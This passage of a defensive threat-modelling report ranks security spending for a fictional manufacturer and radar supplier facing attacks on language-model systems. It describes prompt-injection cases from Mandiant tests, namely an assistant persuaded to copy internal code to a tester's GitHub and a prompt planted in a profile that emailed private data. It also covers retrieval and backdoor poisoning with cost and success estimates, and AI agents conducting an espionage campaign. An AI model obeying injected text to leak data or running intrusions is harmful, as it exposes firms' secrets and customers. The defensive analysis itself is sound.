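The atlas can't show how frequent attacks are, because it is a selection of noteworthy reports and doesn't count all the attacks or everyone who could have been attacked. The 35,000 attack sessions on Pillar Security's decoy are recorded as one case, and so is a laboratory demonstration that may have worked only once. One of the "real incidents" is a published guide to extracting system prompts and didn't involve an attack on a company.

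Publication also favours novelty. A researcher can present a new way to hijack an agent at a conference, but wouldn't be invited to talk about one more false invoice among the thousands sent each year. Payment fraud doesn't appear in the atlas because it covers only attacks that involve language models. A firm can use the atlas to list possible attacks, but not to show that any of them is more common than an ordinary false invoice.

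Mandiant's September 2026 report has a different bias. Pogorelec writes that prompt injection remains a primary attack vector in Mandiant's tests of companies' AI systems, alongside poor file permissions and access controls. These tests measure how often injection works when someone tries it. Clients pay the testers to attack the AI, so they try injection every time, but a criminal who could trick an accounts clerk instead might never try it.

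They are still useful for estimating the damage. In one test, Mandiant's staff told an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a key to their own GitHub account. GitHub was an approved address, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code to the account. The manufacturer's code agent could do the same, even with a list of permitted addresses.

In Mandiant's March report, testers got into a user's profile through a permissions flaw and saved a prompt there, which made the agent email them private data whenever the user logged in. Several chatbots that looked up order numbers also passed SQL injection through to the database. In both cases the testers exploited an ordinary application flaw, and fixing it would have protected the firm whether or not the model could resist prompt injection.

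The incident evidence therefore matches the table on one point, that there are no known victims of criminal attacks using poisoned documents or training data. It isn't enough to rank the other attacks.

### An order of spending for the manufacturer

The manufacturer should give early priority to controls that are cheap, weaken several attacks at once, or limit a loss it couldn't easily absorb. It shouldn't just work down the table of returns, because an attacker's return isn't the same as the victim's loss. For example, stolen computing is lucrative for a thief but costs the manufacturer little, because it owns the server.

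Suppose the manufacturer has 100 working days for this in the first year. The split below is a guess, but the order matters more than the exact numbers.

| Order | Work | Days | Attacks it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment rules | 5 | Payment fraud, and any injection or poisoning that ends in a payment |
| 2 | No public address, logins on every service, separate keys, spending limits | 15 | Stolen computing, intrusion |
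| 3 | Passkeys, short sessions, corrected file permissions | 30 | Theft through a staff account, retrieval poisoning |
| 4 | Patching and pinned packages | 15 | Known flaws, malicious packages |
| 5 | The invoice form, separate ticket and code agents, outbound rules | 24 | Injection |
| 6 | Owners and approvals for important wiki pages | 5 | Retrieval poisoning |
| 7 | Half a day of attack tests each month | 6 | Whatever the tests uncover |

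The payment rules take 5% of the time and weaken four of the six attacks. They come first even if one is convinced that injection is the coming threat, because an invoice containing an injected prompt is still subject to the same phone call. The manufacturer can switch off the old invoice assistant's mailbox search, links and replies in an afternoon, and leave them off until the redesigned assistant is ready.

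The manufacturer can also stop the quarterly fine-tune immediately. Slow training poisoning has the worst return in the table and wouldn't justify much spending on defense, but stopping the fine-tune saves work.

The table of returns has no row for patching packages, because the thieves who altered LiteLLM paid nothing extra for each victim and didn't choose their victims. The formula ranks attackers who spend money to target the manufacturer specifically. For attackers who hit everyone who installs a package, the number of incidents is a somewhat better guide, and packages have the most real incidents in the atlas.

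News from December 2026 may change the fourth item. The NCSC now wants firms to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A small IT department with 15 days a year can't patch everything that fast, but it can reduce the number of services outsiders can reach and keep the fast patching for the few that remain, such as the mail gateway and the remote login.

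The fifth item costs more per attack prevented than the first two, which could be a reason to postpone it. But the ticket agent can already reach source code and customer records, and one successful attack could cost far more than a $50,000 invoice. The manufacturer should separate the ticket and code agents first, then build the invoice form.

Paid filters against injection and scanners for backdoored weights aren't on the list. A free filter is worth spending an hour on. Buying a better one makes sense only after the agents' permissions are narrow, because a filter only reduces the number of successful injections, and the permissions determine how much damage each one can do.

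### The same exercise for a defence supplier

A fictional firm with 300 staff makes radar parts. It runs an open-weight model that retrieves from its drawings, and it fears a foreign intelligence service more than a thief.

Suppose the drawings are worth $5 million to that service. Even slow training poisoning, at $2,000, then breaks even with a 0.04% chance of success. Every route in the table is profitable, so the spy will choose between them by how likely each is to work, how soon, and whether the supplier will notice. A spy loses more from detection than a fraudster does, because a supplier that knows about the theft can change the design, whereas a fraudster can write to another firm.

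A stolen staff account comes first on that basis. It gives the spy the drawings themselves, and using it looks like normal work. An assistant that explains technical documents also means the spy doesn't have to learn radar engineering. Malicious packages come next, as in the North Korean attack on Mastra.

Injection moves up too, because the spy wants documents and doesn't need to convince a clerk of anything. Slow poisoning moves up less than one might expect, because a spy can afford it but injection is cheaper and works sooner. Using the earlier guesses, getting the model to follow an outsider's text costs about $2,300 per success by injection ($300 per attempt, with a 13% success rate) and about $18,000 through a backdoor ($2,000 per attempt, with an 11% success rate).

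That changes if the supplier defends itself well. Once no outside text reaches the model, outsiders can't inject prompts, and the remaining ways to influence it are altered weights, malicious software and people on the staff. A patient attacker would then have a reason to plant a backdoor. Weight checks and vetting would not have been worth buying first, but the supplier should take them more seriously after it has isolated the model.

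Its order of spending would be:

1. Hardware keys for every login, and permissions by project, so that one account opens only a few drawings.
2. No mail, web pages or supplier files in the system that holds the drawings, and no outgoing connections from it.
3. Approved packages and weights only, with urgent patches applied the same day.
4. Logs of searches and retrieved documents, and somebody with time to read them.
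5. No fine-tuning on drawings, or a separate model for each project.

The payment rules still belong in the first month. They take five days, and ordinary criminals will keep writing to the supplier's accounts department whether or not spies are also targeting the company. Stolen computing now ranks last among the losses, but an open model server would also expose the drawings, so the supplier still has to close it.

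Small suppliers used to have some protection because attacking them took more effort than it was worth. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* summarises an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which AI agents mapped targets, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed the results for a group called GTG-1002. If agents do most of that work, a spy can justify investigating a 300-person firm on the chance that it holds one useful file.

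### When to repeat the comparison

The NCSC's post of 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), holds that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, likewise reports that it wants them to revisit their risk assessments. A firm that finished its threat model in the summer should therefore at least recheck what it exposes to the internet. These later changes would be reasons to redo the whole table:

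| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a new tool, connector or source of outside text | The value within reach of an injection |
| The firm replaces or fine-tunes its model | The chance that the model follows planted text |
| Someone weakens a payment rule, or staff are found to be skipping one | The chance of success for all four attacks that end in a payment |
| Police or an insurer document money lost to an injection | A guess that the firm can replace with a real figure |
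| An open-weight model takes over a network as well protected as AISI's | The cost of intrusion for anyone with a suitable server |
| A tester repeats AISI's result with defenders at work | The main reason for discounting the $168 |
| The firm wins a defence contract or starts to hold another company's secrets | The list of attackers, which now includes some who don't need cash |

The manufacturer is most likely to miss the change in the third row, because nobody announces it. When a clerk who is behind on the month's invoices stops phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details, the return on four of the six attacks rises up to tenfold without any change in technology. The manufacturer could catch this by phoning a few suppliers each quarter to ask whether anyone had called to confirm their new details.
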